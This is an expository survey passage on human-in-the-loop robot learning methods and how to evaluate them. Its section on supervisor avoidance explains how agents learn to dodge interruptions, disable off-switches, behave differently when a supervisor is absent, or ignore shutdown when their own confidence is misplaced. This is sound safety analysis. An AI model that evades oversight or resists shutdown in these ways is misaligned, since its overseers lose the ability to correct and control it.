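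Another problem with RLIF is that takeovers carry little information. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (2026) tested RLIF on Lunar Lander, a simple simulated task, starting from a policy that succeeded about half the time. The policy lost its existing skill and needed highly informative interventions to succeed. A version with a penalty for straying from the original policy succeeded significantly more often.

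Engineers could also learn when people intervene instead of assuming it. *MILE* (2025) presents a model that predicts when a person will step in and what she will do. In a study on a real robot, people intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds did, and better than always predicting no intervention.

### Practice with a person standing by

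RLIF gives the robot no signal of whether it completed the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL that adds one. An operator first records examples of success and failure for about five minutes, and the researchers train a classifier to distinguish them using camera images. The classifier gives a reward only when the task is complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practicing while she watches. When it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, she takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob pushed and twisted to move the arm. Training continues in the background, and the robot regularly receives the updated policy.

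HIL-SERL keeps its data in two stores. The first holds the demonstrations and the person's steps during takeovers, and the second holds every step from practice, including the takeovers. Half of every training batch comes from each store, so each takeover step is sampled more often than each of the robot's own steps, as in intervention weighted regression.

From these batches, the system trains a value network Q with the same kind of target as ThriftyDAgger's, and it trains the policy to choose actions with a high Q. With a discount of 0.98, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.36 now and one 100 steps away is worth 0.13, so the policy learns to finish quickly. Imitation methods don't reward speed and tend to reproduce the demonstrator's pace. The policy can also improve on the person's actions, because it is trained to achieve a high Q rather than to match them.

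The researchers compared HIL-SERL with a policy trained by HG-DAgger on the same number of episodes and interventions. They tested each policy 100 times per task, and HIL-SERL succeeded every time on every task in this table:

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success, imitation | Seconds per run, imitation | Seconds per run, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
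| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
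| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

For the last two tasks, the imitation policy learned from demonstrations alone, because taking over during a fast movement is impractical. The paper's summary gives a training time of 1 to 2.5 hours, which fits every task except the timing belt. A policy that succeeds 100 times in a row could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

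Luo and colleagues tested how much the takeovers contributed by replacing them with 200 demonstrations on three tasks. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard but stayed at 100% for the pan flip. Without takeovers or demonstrations, success was 0% on all three. The takeovers therefore mattered a great deal when the task required careful adjustment while parts were touching, but they weren't needed for the pan flip.

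Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early in training, because this makes the robot overestimate its chances of success.

### Where HIL-SERL falls short

More generally, HIL-SERL can assign a high value to a mistake that a person later corrects. In the mug example, it gives a reward of 1 at step ten and 0 at every other step. With a discount of 0.98, a step-six action followed by success at step ten earns 0.98⁴, or about 0.92, even though the robot was tilting the mug and a person had to rescue it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured this on steps that they had identified as mistakes. On all five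 of their tasks, HIL-SERL's value estimates for these steps were higher than the discounted reward that the runs eventually earned. The runs had succeeded only because someone stepped in, so even that reward overstated how good the robot's actions were.

Their method, PACT, lowers the values of the mistakes. It first trains a small network on the demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. When the estimate drops shortly before a takeover, PACT marks the steps from the drop onward as suspect. It then compares two values in the situation where the person took over, one for her action and one for the action the policy would have chosen. If the policy's action has the higher value, the estimates must be wrong (assuming she knew better), and PACT subtracts the difference from the targets of the suspect steps:

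new target = old target − w × (value of the policy's action − value of her action)

The weight w is 1 at the last suspect step and falls quickly for earlier ones. Suppose the suspect steps are four, five and six, and the policy's action has a value of 0.9 while hers has a value of 0.8. The targets then fall by about 0.1 at step six, 0.02 at step five and 0.005 at step four. PACT also trains the policy directly to move toward her action and away from its own.

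On five tasks with a real arm, PACT raised the average success rate from 58.0% to 82.5%. It cut the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%, and average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. The largest gain was on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where the success rate rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that the progress estimate may be unreliable in tasks with repetitive movements, which would make PACT penalize the wrong steps.

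*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It penalizes the last three robot steps before a takeover by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, starting with the most recent. In the mug example, these are steps six, five and four, so step four gets a small penalty even though it wasn't a mistake. The penalties are small next to the reward of 10 for success, and they apply only to the first two takeovers in a run, so that a run with many takeovers can still earn a good score. Res-HIL also freezes a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and learns only a residual policy.

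The two methods did about equally well at putting a peg in a hole, but HIL-SERL never learned to route a cable around an obstacle and plug it in:

| Task | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in hole, hard | 94% | 96% |
| Inserting a vent lid | 84% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 0% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 0% | 100% |

HIL-SERL was faster on the three insertion tasks, at 2.0 to 2.7 seconds per successful run compared with 2.7 to 6.0 for Res-HIL. Some of its speed on the vent came from pushing the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. Iavorskaia and colleagues counted these runs as failures, and HIL-SERL would have scored 100% otherwise. An outcome reward only trains a robot to reach the outcome, so if the method matters, the reward has to account for it too.

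Res-HIL was also tested on the easy peg task with parts of the method removed. The full method reached 100% in 8 minutes. Without the penalties before takeovers, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and the robot still needed frequent help. Without the term that trains the residual policy to copy the person's corrections, it reached only 20%. In this experiment, learning from the fact that someone intervened helped, but learning from the person's corrections helped much more.

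Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, report the largest gap. ReF-HIL learns a separate set of values from successful human experience, and it uses these to keep the robot from undervaluing what the person did. It ranks up to ten robot steps before each takeover below the person's way of acting, and it limits the robot's search for better actions to the neighborhood of human ones. Five tasks with a real arm gave these results:

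| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing a two-branch cable | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, depending on the task. Limiting the search didn't always help. Without the limit, success at fitting the gear rose from 95% to 100%, and the robot finished in about half the time.

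Here HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on every task, but in the original experiments HIL-SERL won every time. Different training times probably explain part of this. The original HIL-SERL policies trained for one to six hours, while Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 for each of the others. The tasks, robots and operators also differed, and in each 2026 paper the people who ran HIL-SERL were promoting a rival method. These papers suggest that HIL-SERL is hard to get working in another laboratory, at least within an hour or so, and that it is weakest on long tasks with several stages, but they don't show that the original results were wrong.

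### RECAP and π*0.6

HIL-SERL trains a small network for a single task. Physical Intelligence developed RECAP for VLAs, which have billions of parameters and produce movements in a way that makes the usual reinforcement learning algorithms hard to apply. The company used RECAP to train π*0.6.

RECAP starts with a VLA pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then adapts it to each task in rounds. Engineers first train it on demonstrations of the task. The robot then does the task many times, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert who can take over by teleoperation, and people mark each run as a success or a failure. Engineers use all the data to train a *value function*, a network that estimates how many steps remain until success. Each step counts as 1, and a failure adds a large penalty.

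The value function makes it possible to judge each action by its *advantage*, meaning how much better things went than expected:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value after those steps − value now

Fifty steps take one second. Suppose the value function estimates that the robot is 400 steps from success, a value of −400, and one second later estimates that it is 330 steps away. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot made 20 more steps of progress than expected. If it fumbles and the estimate is still 400 steps after a second, the advantage is −50.

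Engineers then train the VLA on all the data, good and bad, with text added to its input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is working, the text always reads "positive", so the VLA produces the kind of action that was marked positive in training. The engineers choose the cutoff so that about 40% of the new data counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10%, because the policy trained on demonstrations was reliable but slow.

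RECAP skips this calculation for corrections. Physical Intelligence marks every action the expert took as positive, on the assumption that experts always give good corrections. In the mug example, steps seven to nine are therefore positive, and the value function determines the marks for the other seven steps. RECAP doesn't count the takeover itself against steps five and six, so they get a negative mark only if the value function shows the run going badly at that point. The calculation could also miss a mistake made less than a second before a takeover, since the value 50 steps later would reflect the expert's repair.

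The results come from a two-armed robot, with strict time limits that ranged from 200 seconds for an espresso to 600 seconds for a box:

| Task | New runs per round (alone / with corrections) | Final success | Throughput (successes per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 / 0 | Over 90% | Up 50% over two rounds |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 450 / 287 | Below 90%, with about half as many failures | More than doubled |
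| Making a double espresso | 414 / 429 | Over 90%, with about half as many failures | More than doubled |
| Assembling, labeling and stacking boxes | 600 / 360 | About 90% for folding and labeling | Fell in the first round, then doubled |

The baseline in each row is the same model after training on demonstrations of the task, so the gains come from the robot's practice and the corrections together. Physical Intelligence also had the robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

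Another experiment tested whether RECAP could stop a robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper presents this as a success for reinforcement learning without corrections. However, its appendix lists 280 and 378 runs with corrections for the same experiment, so it's unclear whether practice alone fixed the fault.

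### What corrections can and cannot fix

Physical Intelligence reports that the corrections showed the policy how to avoid catastrophic failures and recover from mistakes, and led it to solutions it wouldn't have found by itself. But the company considers them unlikely to fix everything, because taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts can't guarantee corrections of consistent quality, and people can't improve subtle aspects of the robot's behavior, such as its overall speed. The company notes that these limits contradict the theory behind DAgger, which treats the person's actions as ideal.

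Physical Intelligence tested part of this claim in a version of the paper presented at a 2026 robotics conference. A policy trained on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own practice runs, did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts than one trained on all the data. However, according to the 2025 version, the company collected no corrections for this task. If that was still true, the experiment measured the value of practice compared with demonstrations and provides little evidence about corrections. The company reports that the relative usefulness of corrections and practice varied by task, and that using both generally worked best.

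RECAP also delays the effect of a correction, because the policy changes only at the end of a training round, which uses an average of about 200 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people naturally expect a robot not to repeat a mistake they have just corrected. When a robot learns in batches, people may not be able to tell which of their corrections taught it something. With HIL-SERL, an operator can see the robot change while she is still working with it.

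For T-shirts and shorts, Physical Intelligence gave up on corrections because the policy had become nearly as fast as the expert operators, which made it hard to step in usefully. The 50% gain in throughput came from 600 runs that the robot did alone, with people only judging the results.

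## Keeping a robot from learning to avoid its supervisor

When a robot learns by reinforcement learning, a takeover can reduce its reward, and it may then learn to avoid takeovers instead of doing the task well. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside, which matters more. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in to keep it dry. If half its trips earn nothing, the average trip earns 0.5, so the robot earns more by staying indoors and sorting.

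### When the robot's choice isn't what happens

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyze this problem by extending the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The standard model consists of situations s, actions a, a rule for which situation follows each action, a reward R(s, a) and a discount γ. They add a function

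P_A(a | π, s)

which is the probability that the robot carries out action a in situation s when its policy is π. If nobody interferes, this is simply the policy's own probability, π(a | s). If a person takes over, her action replaces the policy's, as in HG-DAgger. The function depends on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation before letting the robot act. The extended model is a *modified-action Markov decision process*.

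Training a robot on overrides can create two incentives. An *adversarial state incentive* rewards a policy for steering toward situations where people override it less, such as parts of a building that the supervisor can't see. An *adversarial policy incentive* rewards it for making choices that don't trigger an override. "Adversarial" can be misleading, since a robot that slows down because its supervisor stops it for speeding is also responding to an adversarial policy incentive.

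### What each learning rule does with an override

*Direct reward maximization* looks for the policy with the highest average total reward:

π = argmax E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … | π]

Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and build on the best, work this way. The total reflects what happened, including overrides, so this rule allows both incentives.

*Q-learning* gives each action a value:

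Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

This is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′. The formula counts that action even if the supervisor never lets the robot take it, so P_A doesn't appear. Langlois and Everitt prove that the resulting policy is the best one for a world without overrides, so Q-learning has neither incentive. But Q-learning ignores anything else that changes the robot's actions, such as a damaged motor, so it doesn't teach a robot to avoid damaging itself.

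*Sarsa* replaces the best next action with a particular one, a′:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

In *virtual Sarsa*, a′ is the action the policy would choose, and the result is the same as with Q-learning. In *empirical Sarsa*, a′ is the action the robot actually carried out, which may be the supervisor's. Overrides that reduce the robot's reward then lower the value of the situations where they happen. But the robot still picks its current action as if nobody will override it, so empirical Sarsa has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

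These results describe where training ends up if it keeps a separate value for each action in each situation and tries every such pair an unlimited number of times. Overrides can prevent those unlimited trials, and for some problems the equations for empirical Sarsa have no solution.

### A short route and a long route

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a mug. The short route has a penalty of 1 and crosses a room where the supervisor is sitting. If the robot crosses the room fast, she stops it 80% of the time, which ends the run without a delivery. If it crosses slowly, she leaves it alone, but the reward for delivery is only 8. The long route has a penalty of 4 and is out of her sight, so the robot always delivers at full speed. Rewards are not discounted.

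Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value the short route at 10 − 1 = 9 and the long one at 10 − 4 = 6. The robot takes the short route at full speed, and the supervisor keeps stopping it, so the robot's average return is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.

If it entered the room, Empirical Sarsa would also cross it fast, since a fast delivery is worth 10 and a slow one 8. But its estimate of the room's value includes the stops, so the short route is worth only 1 and the robot takes the long one.

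A robot that maximizes reward compares whole policies. The short route is worth 1 at full speed and 7 at low speed, so the robot crosses the room slowly, as the supervisor wanted. But if a slow delivery earned only 6, the slow crossing would be worth 5 and the robot would take the long route. Maximizing reward can therefore make the robot considerate or evasive, depending on which behavior is worth more.

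| Learning rule | Value of short route | Value of long route | What the robot does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | 9 | 6 | Short route, fast | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1 | 6 | Long route | 6 |
| Reward maximization | 7 | 6 | Short route, slow | 7 |

Whether the stops affect what Q-learning learns also depends on how engineers record them. If they record "go fast" as the robot's action even when the supervisor stopped it, Q-learning counts the stops as part of the environment. Going fast then has an average reward of 2, so the robot chooses the slow crossing. If the supervisor stopped the robot 80% of the time at any speed, it would choose the long route.

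### Interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong had already defined what it would mean for a learning agent not to care about interruptions. They describe an interrupted policy as a mixture:

INT(π) = θ I(s) π_INT + (1 − θ I(s)) π

I(s) indicates whether situation s calls for an interruption, π_INT is the policy the agent follows while interrupted, and θ is the maximum probability that the interruption takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite many interruptions, its own policy π still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted the agent again.

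In one example, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by going to a second place, where a person may force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount of 0.5, the options are worth 1.8 and 2 in total without interruptions. If the person interrupts at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays where it is. A safely interruptible agent still learns that the second option is better.

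Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. One change makes Sarsa safely interruptible, and Langlois and Everitt later called the modified version virtual Sarsa. The proofs require interruptions to be uncertain at first and to become certain only slowly, so that the agent can still try everything.

Their aim is an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. Forbidding the agent to seek them seems too strict for robot-gated systems, which are designed to ask for takeovers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) still requires that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests but allows it to cause them, since encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe.

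### Tests in small simulated worlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two learning algorithms on a grid where an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The shorter path to the goal runs through a corridor where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which leaves it stuck until the run ends. A longer path passes a button that turns off the interruptions, and the researchers wanted the agent to ignore it. A2C, which learns the value of the policy it is following, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, did not learn to use it, but only because the researchers had changed the algorithm to learn from the action it carried out instead of the one it proposed.

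Both algorithms failed the *absent-supervisor* test. A supervisor is present in half of the runs, and the agent can see whether one is there. An agent that takes a shortcut to the goal loses 30 points if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Q-learning is unaffected by overrides, but that doesn't help here because the supervisor's penalty is part of the reward that Q-learning maximizes.

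Langlois and Everitt built a test in which the supervisor's decision depends on the policy as a whole. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, with a 10% chance of getting the other one. In either place it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing it properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more. Before a real attempt, the supervisor runs the policy in simulation, and if it exploits the flaw there, she forces the agent to abort, which costs 3. The last column of the table is worked out from these rules:

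| Learning rule | Place chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, must abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does it properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended the same way. Choosing reality and always doing the task properly would have earned an average of 1.8. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of these despite their low scores, because the supervisor catches them constantly and can see that the reward is flawed.

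They also ran the off-switch test alongside a second test, in which the agent can drink whisky for a small reward but then acts mostly at random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. To get both right, engineers would have to record the supervisor's stops as changes to the agent's action and the whisky's effect as part of the environment.

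### The off-switch game

An agent that ignores interruptions also learns nothing from them. That is fine when a person is only keeping the robot out of the rain, but not when she stops it because it is driving too fast. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, assume instead that a person who stops a robot probably has a reason. Their robot tries to do what is valuable to her, but it is unsure of the value U of its planned action. It can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action (U) or switches the robot off (0). The gain from waiting is

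Δ = E[π_H(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π_H(U) is the probability that she allows an action of value U. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either. Like the methods that learn a reward function from pushes, this treats what she does as evidence about what she wants.

Suppose the robot's action is worth 10 with probability p (at least one half) and −10 otherwise, and the supervisor misjudges it with probability e. The gain from waiting for her decision is then Δ = 10(1 − p − e), so waiting is better only if she is wrong less often than the robot.

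| Robot's confidence that the action is good | She never errs | She errs 10% of the time | She errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The robot has less incentive to wait for the person as it becomes more confident, and once it is certain, it will act without her if it expects her to make even one mistake. Sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Engineers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

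The more serious objection is that the robot's confidence may be misplaced. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot that can do something safe worth 1 or something risky worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases a programming error flips the sign of the second term, so the robot computes 2 + 52θ and always prefers the risky action. In half of those cases the person loses 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, more than she could gain from the rest. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. If engineers hard-code shutdown so that it doesn't depend on the robot's reward calculation, she can gain 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot still has an incentive to avoid situations where the command works, if it can.

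Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a less extreme error in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). When the robot's list of features lacked something the person cared about, it obeyed her less than it should have, and she could be better off with a robot that always followed orders. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient. They suggest that the robot obey the first several orders while checking whether its own model would have led it to take the same actions. If the model would often have led it to act differently, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

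Deference can fail even when the person makes no mistakes and the model is right. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person wants to delete files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the AI assistant knows which version its code fits. Always asking her earns an average payoff of 1, but running code for the older version without asking, and asking only about code for the newer one, earns 1.75. A robot whose wrist camera shows something its supervisor can't see is in a similar position. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

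### Where the methods in use fall

HG-DAgger and other methods that only copy actions use no reward and no estimate of the future, so neither incentive arises. But the choice of which steps to copy can still teach a robot to avoid its supervisor. Suppose a policy takes a short route and a long route equally often, the supervisor interrupts 80% of the short runs, and engineers drop the robot's steps before each takeover, as Sirius does. If the robot chooses its route during the dropped steps, the remaining data contain one short choice for every five long ones. A policy trained on these data will tend to take the long route.

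Penalty-based methods resemble the absent-supervisor test. With *RLIF*'s penalty of 1 per takeover, crossing the room fast in the two-route example brings an average penalty of 0.8, while crossing slowly and going around out of sight both bring none, so the reward doesn't favor working carefully over working unwatched. Expert intervention learning has the same weakness, because it counts every action the supervisor allows as good enough. Res-HIL's penalties are so small compared with its reward for success that its robot has little to gain by taking a detour to avoid them.

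HIL-SERL rewards only success, and its training targets use the action the current policy would choose next, so in theory it resembles virtual Sarsa and takeovers don't affect what it learns. If anything, it tends to overvalue mistakes that a person later repairs, which probably makes the robot more willing to get into situations where someone rescues it. RECAP's value function learns from how runs actually turned out, including the takeovers, so it is closer to empirical Sarsa. The robot could learn to favor situations where experts help or avoid those where they slow it down.

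No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of these methods teaches a physical robot to avoid its supervisor. The evidence consists of proofs, grid worlds and other small simulations. The problem was unlikely to appear in the robot experiments, because most used arms at a fixed workstation in full view of the operator. A robot that moves around a building, or one of dozens that share a few supervisors, would have more chances to learn where nobody is watching.

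## Judging whether the corrections worked

A supervisor will correct a robot less often if it has learned to do its job, but also if it has learned to work where she can't see it. Engineers therefore can't tell from the number of corrections alone whether the corrections improved the policy. They use several other measures, each of which is incomplete.

The most direct measure is how often the robot succeeds without help. Engineers run the policy alone a fixed number of times and count the successes. This count doesn't measure how fast the robot works, how much damage its failures do, or how many hours people spent correcting it. The test also requires letting the robot fail, which isn't acceptable if a failure could hurt someone.

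The intervention rate is easier to collect, because supervisors step in anyway. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines it as the share of time steps with an active intervention, averaged over runs. Other researchers count how many times a person steps in, and the two measures can rank robots differently. Suppose a mug-carrying robot needs one takeover of 60 steps in each 300-step run, and a towel-folding robot needs six takeovers of 5 steps each in runs of the same length. The supervisor controls the mug robot for 20% of the time and the towel robot for only 10%, but has to step in six times as often for the towel robot.

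Throughput, the number of successes per hour, combines speed and reliability. In *PathTime-VLA* (2026), a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections succeeded in 57 of 60 runs. Further training by reinforcement learning raised this only to 58, but throughput rose on all three tasks. Failures lower throughput because they use up time. On one task, successful runs took 14.2 seconds, which would allow about 250 an hour, but throughput was about 173. Throughput doesn't account for damage. A robot that succeeds 90 times an hour and ruins ten items scores higher than one that succeeds 80 times and ruins none.

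### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues introduced *return on human effort* in *Fleet-DAgger* to measure what a fleet achieves for the help it gets:

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + human time)

M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, and human time is the total number of time steps that people spend helping. The 1 prevents division by zero. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapted the formula to a single robot:

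return = success rate / (1 + H/T)

The success rate includes runs that a person rescued, and H/T is the human share of all time steps.

Suppose one person looks after one robot for 100 runs of 300 steps each, and each success earns a reward of 1. One policy gets help often and the other rarely:

| | Often helped | Rarely helped |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, including rescued runs | 95 | 80 |
| Steps under human control | 12,000 (40%) | 1,500 (5%) |
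| Return, fleet formula | 95 / 12,001 = 0.008 | 80 / 1,501 = 0.053 |
| Return, single-robot formula | 0.95 / 1.40 = 0.68 | 0.80 / 1.05 = 0.76 |

The rarely helped policy scores better under both formulas, by a factor of almost seven under the first and by 12% under the second. It also fails four times as often. That may be acceptable for folding towels but not for carrying hot coffee, and neither formula accounts for how serious a failure is. Like ThriftyDAgger's burden formula, both also leave out the time a person spends watching the robot, which makes human-gated methods look less demanding than they are.

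The second formula also can't give a team that never fails a score below 0.5, because its denominator can't exceed 2. A robot that a person steers through every run without a failure scores 0.5, the same as a robot that works alone and fails half the time.

### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

Suppose a supervisor took over in 30 of 100 runs in January and in 10 of 100 in June. The policy may have improved, or she may have come to trust it and stopped stepping in. In this invented example, every serious error ruins the run unless she corrects it:

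| Out of 100 runs | January | June, if the policy improved | June, if she trusts it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a serious error | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Takeovers | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures nobody corrected | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Successes in a test without help | 70 | 90 | 70 |

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), trust changed how often people intervened while the robot's skill stayed the same. A robot cleared bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table, and a person could stop it and pick up an object herself. The robot never failed. It started with the glass for ten people and with the bottles for another ten, so that the second group first saw it succeed at something safe. That group intervened 71% less often on the glass and never on the can.

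The intervention rate also depends on who is supervising the robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in when the robot stopped or seemed stuck, while experts gave it more time. One experienced participant admitted that the robot would probably have corrected itself. Replacing novices with experts could therefore lower the rate even if the policy stayed the same. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models of trust to 51 supervisors and classed 59.2% as ambivalent about the robot's performance, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic.

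In a robot-gated system, the intervention rate depends less on the supervisor's trust and more on the detector that calls her. *ARMADA* treats its falling intervention rate as a sign that the robots came to rely less on people. But the rate would also fall if the detector became less sensitive, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends publishing the detector's settings alongside the rate. Counts of how often safety drivers take over from automated cars are similarly ambiguous.

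Scheduled tests in which the robot works without help can show whether the corrections worked. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to press a cable into two clips. With HG-DAgger, the operator's share of control fell from 43.6% in the first round of corrections to 35.1% in the fifth, and the robot and operator together completed all 100 runs of the fifth round. But the policies trained after each of these rounds succeeded alone in only 4 to 9 of 50 runs.

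Ankile and colleagues keep these tests separate from the runs where they collect corrections, partly because operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible and so sometimes intervene in runs that would have succeeded anyway. Intervention counts can therefore overstate failures as well as understate them.

When testing a robot without human help would be too dangerous, engineers can have people review recordings instead. Reviewers watch a random mix of old and new runs, without knowing which policy was in control, and mark every error, including those the supervisor let pass. Ankile and colleagues partly automated a similar job by having a vision-language model label how far each run got, without telling it which policy was running. On 19 runs that people also labeled, the model chose the same stage as the people in 12 and was within one stage in 18, so it can speed up a review but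 shouldn't replace the reviewers.

Engineers can also count failures that nobody corrected, such as badly folded shirts that customers return. If takeovers fall and these failures rise, the supervisor is probably missing errors. If both fall, the policy has probably improved, as long as someone would eventually notice the failures.

### How many runs it takes to see a difference

In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared their own method, Reward-DAgger, with two other robot-gated methods, ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger. They tested each policy alone in 20 runs per task. After two rounds of corrections, the number of successes out of 20 was:

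| Task | Starting policy | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking a block on another | 13 | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Moving bread from a toaster to a bowl | 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Taking two objects out of a basket | 15 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| All four tasks (out of 80) | 39 | 51 | 42 | 44 |

A difference of five percentage points is a single run here. To see how much chance matters, we can calculate the standard error of the difference between two success rates p and q, each measured over n runs:

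standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

On the bread task, Reward-DAgger succeeded 45% of the time and ThriftyDAgger 50%, a gap of 5 points. With 20 trials per method, the standard error of that gap is √(0.2475/20 + 0.25/20) = 0.16, or 16 points. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors, or 32 points, before concluding that one method is better.

The ten-point gap on the basket task, 18 successes against 16, is no more convincing. If the two policies were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about two times in three. Even a gap as wide as the 25 points between Reward-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger at stacking would appear by chance about 18% of the time. Over all 80 runs, Reward-DAgger's lead over ThriftyDAgger is about one and a half standard errors.

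Reward-DAgger improved on the starting policy, from 39 to 51 successes. The evidence that the corrections helped is better than the evidence that Reward-DAgger chose better moments for them than its rivals did. The simulated tests were larger, with 100 runs after each round and three repetitions of the training. Reward-DAgger finished first on two of the four tasks and close to the best on the other two.

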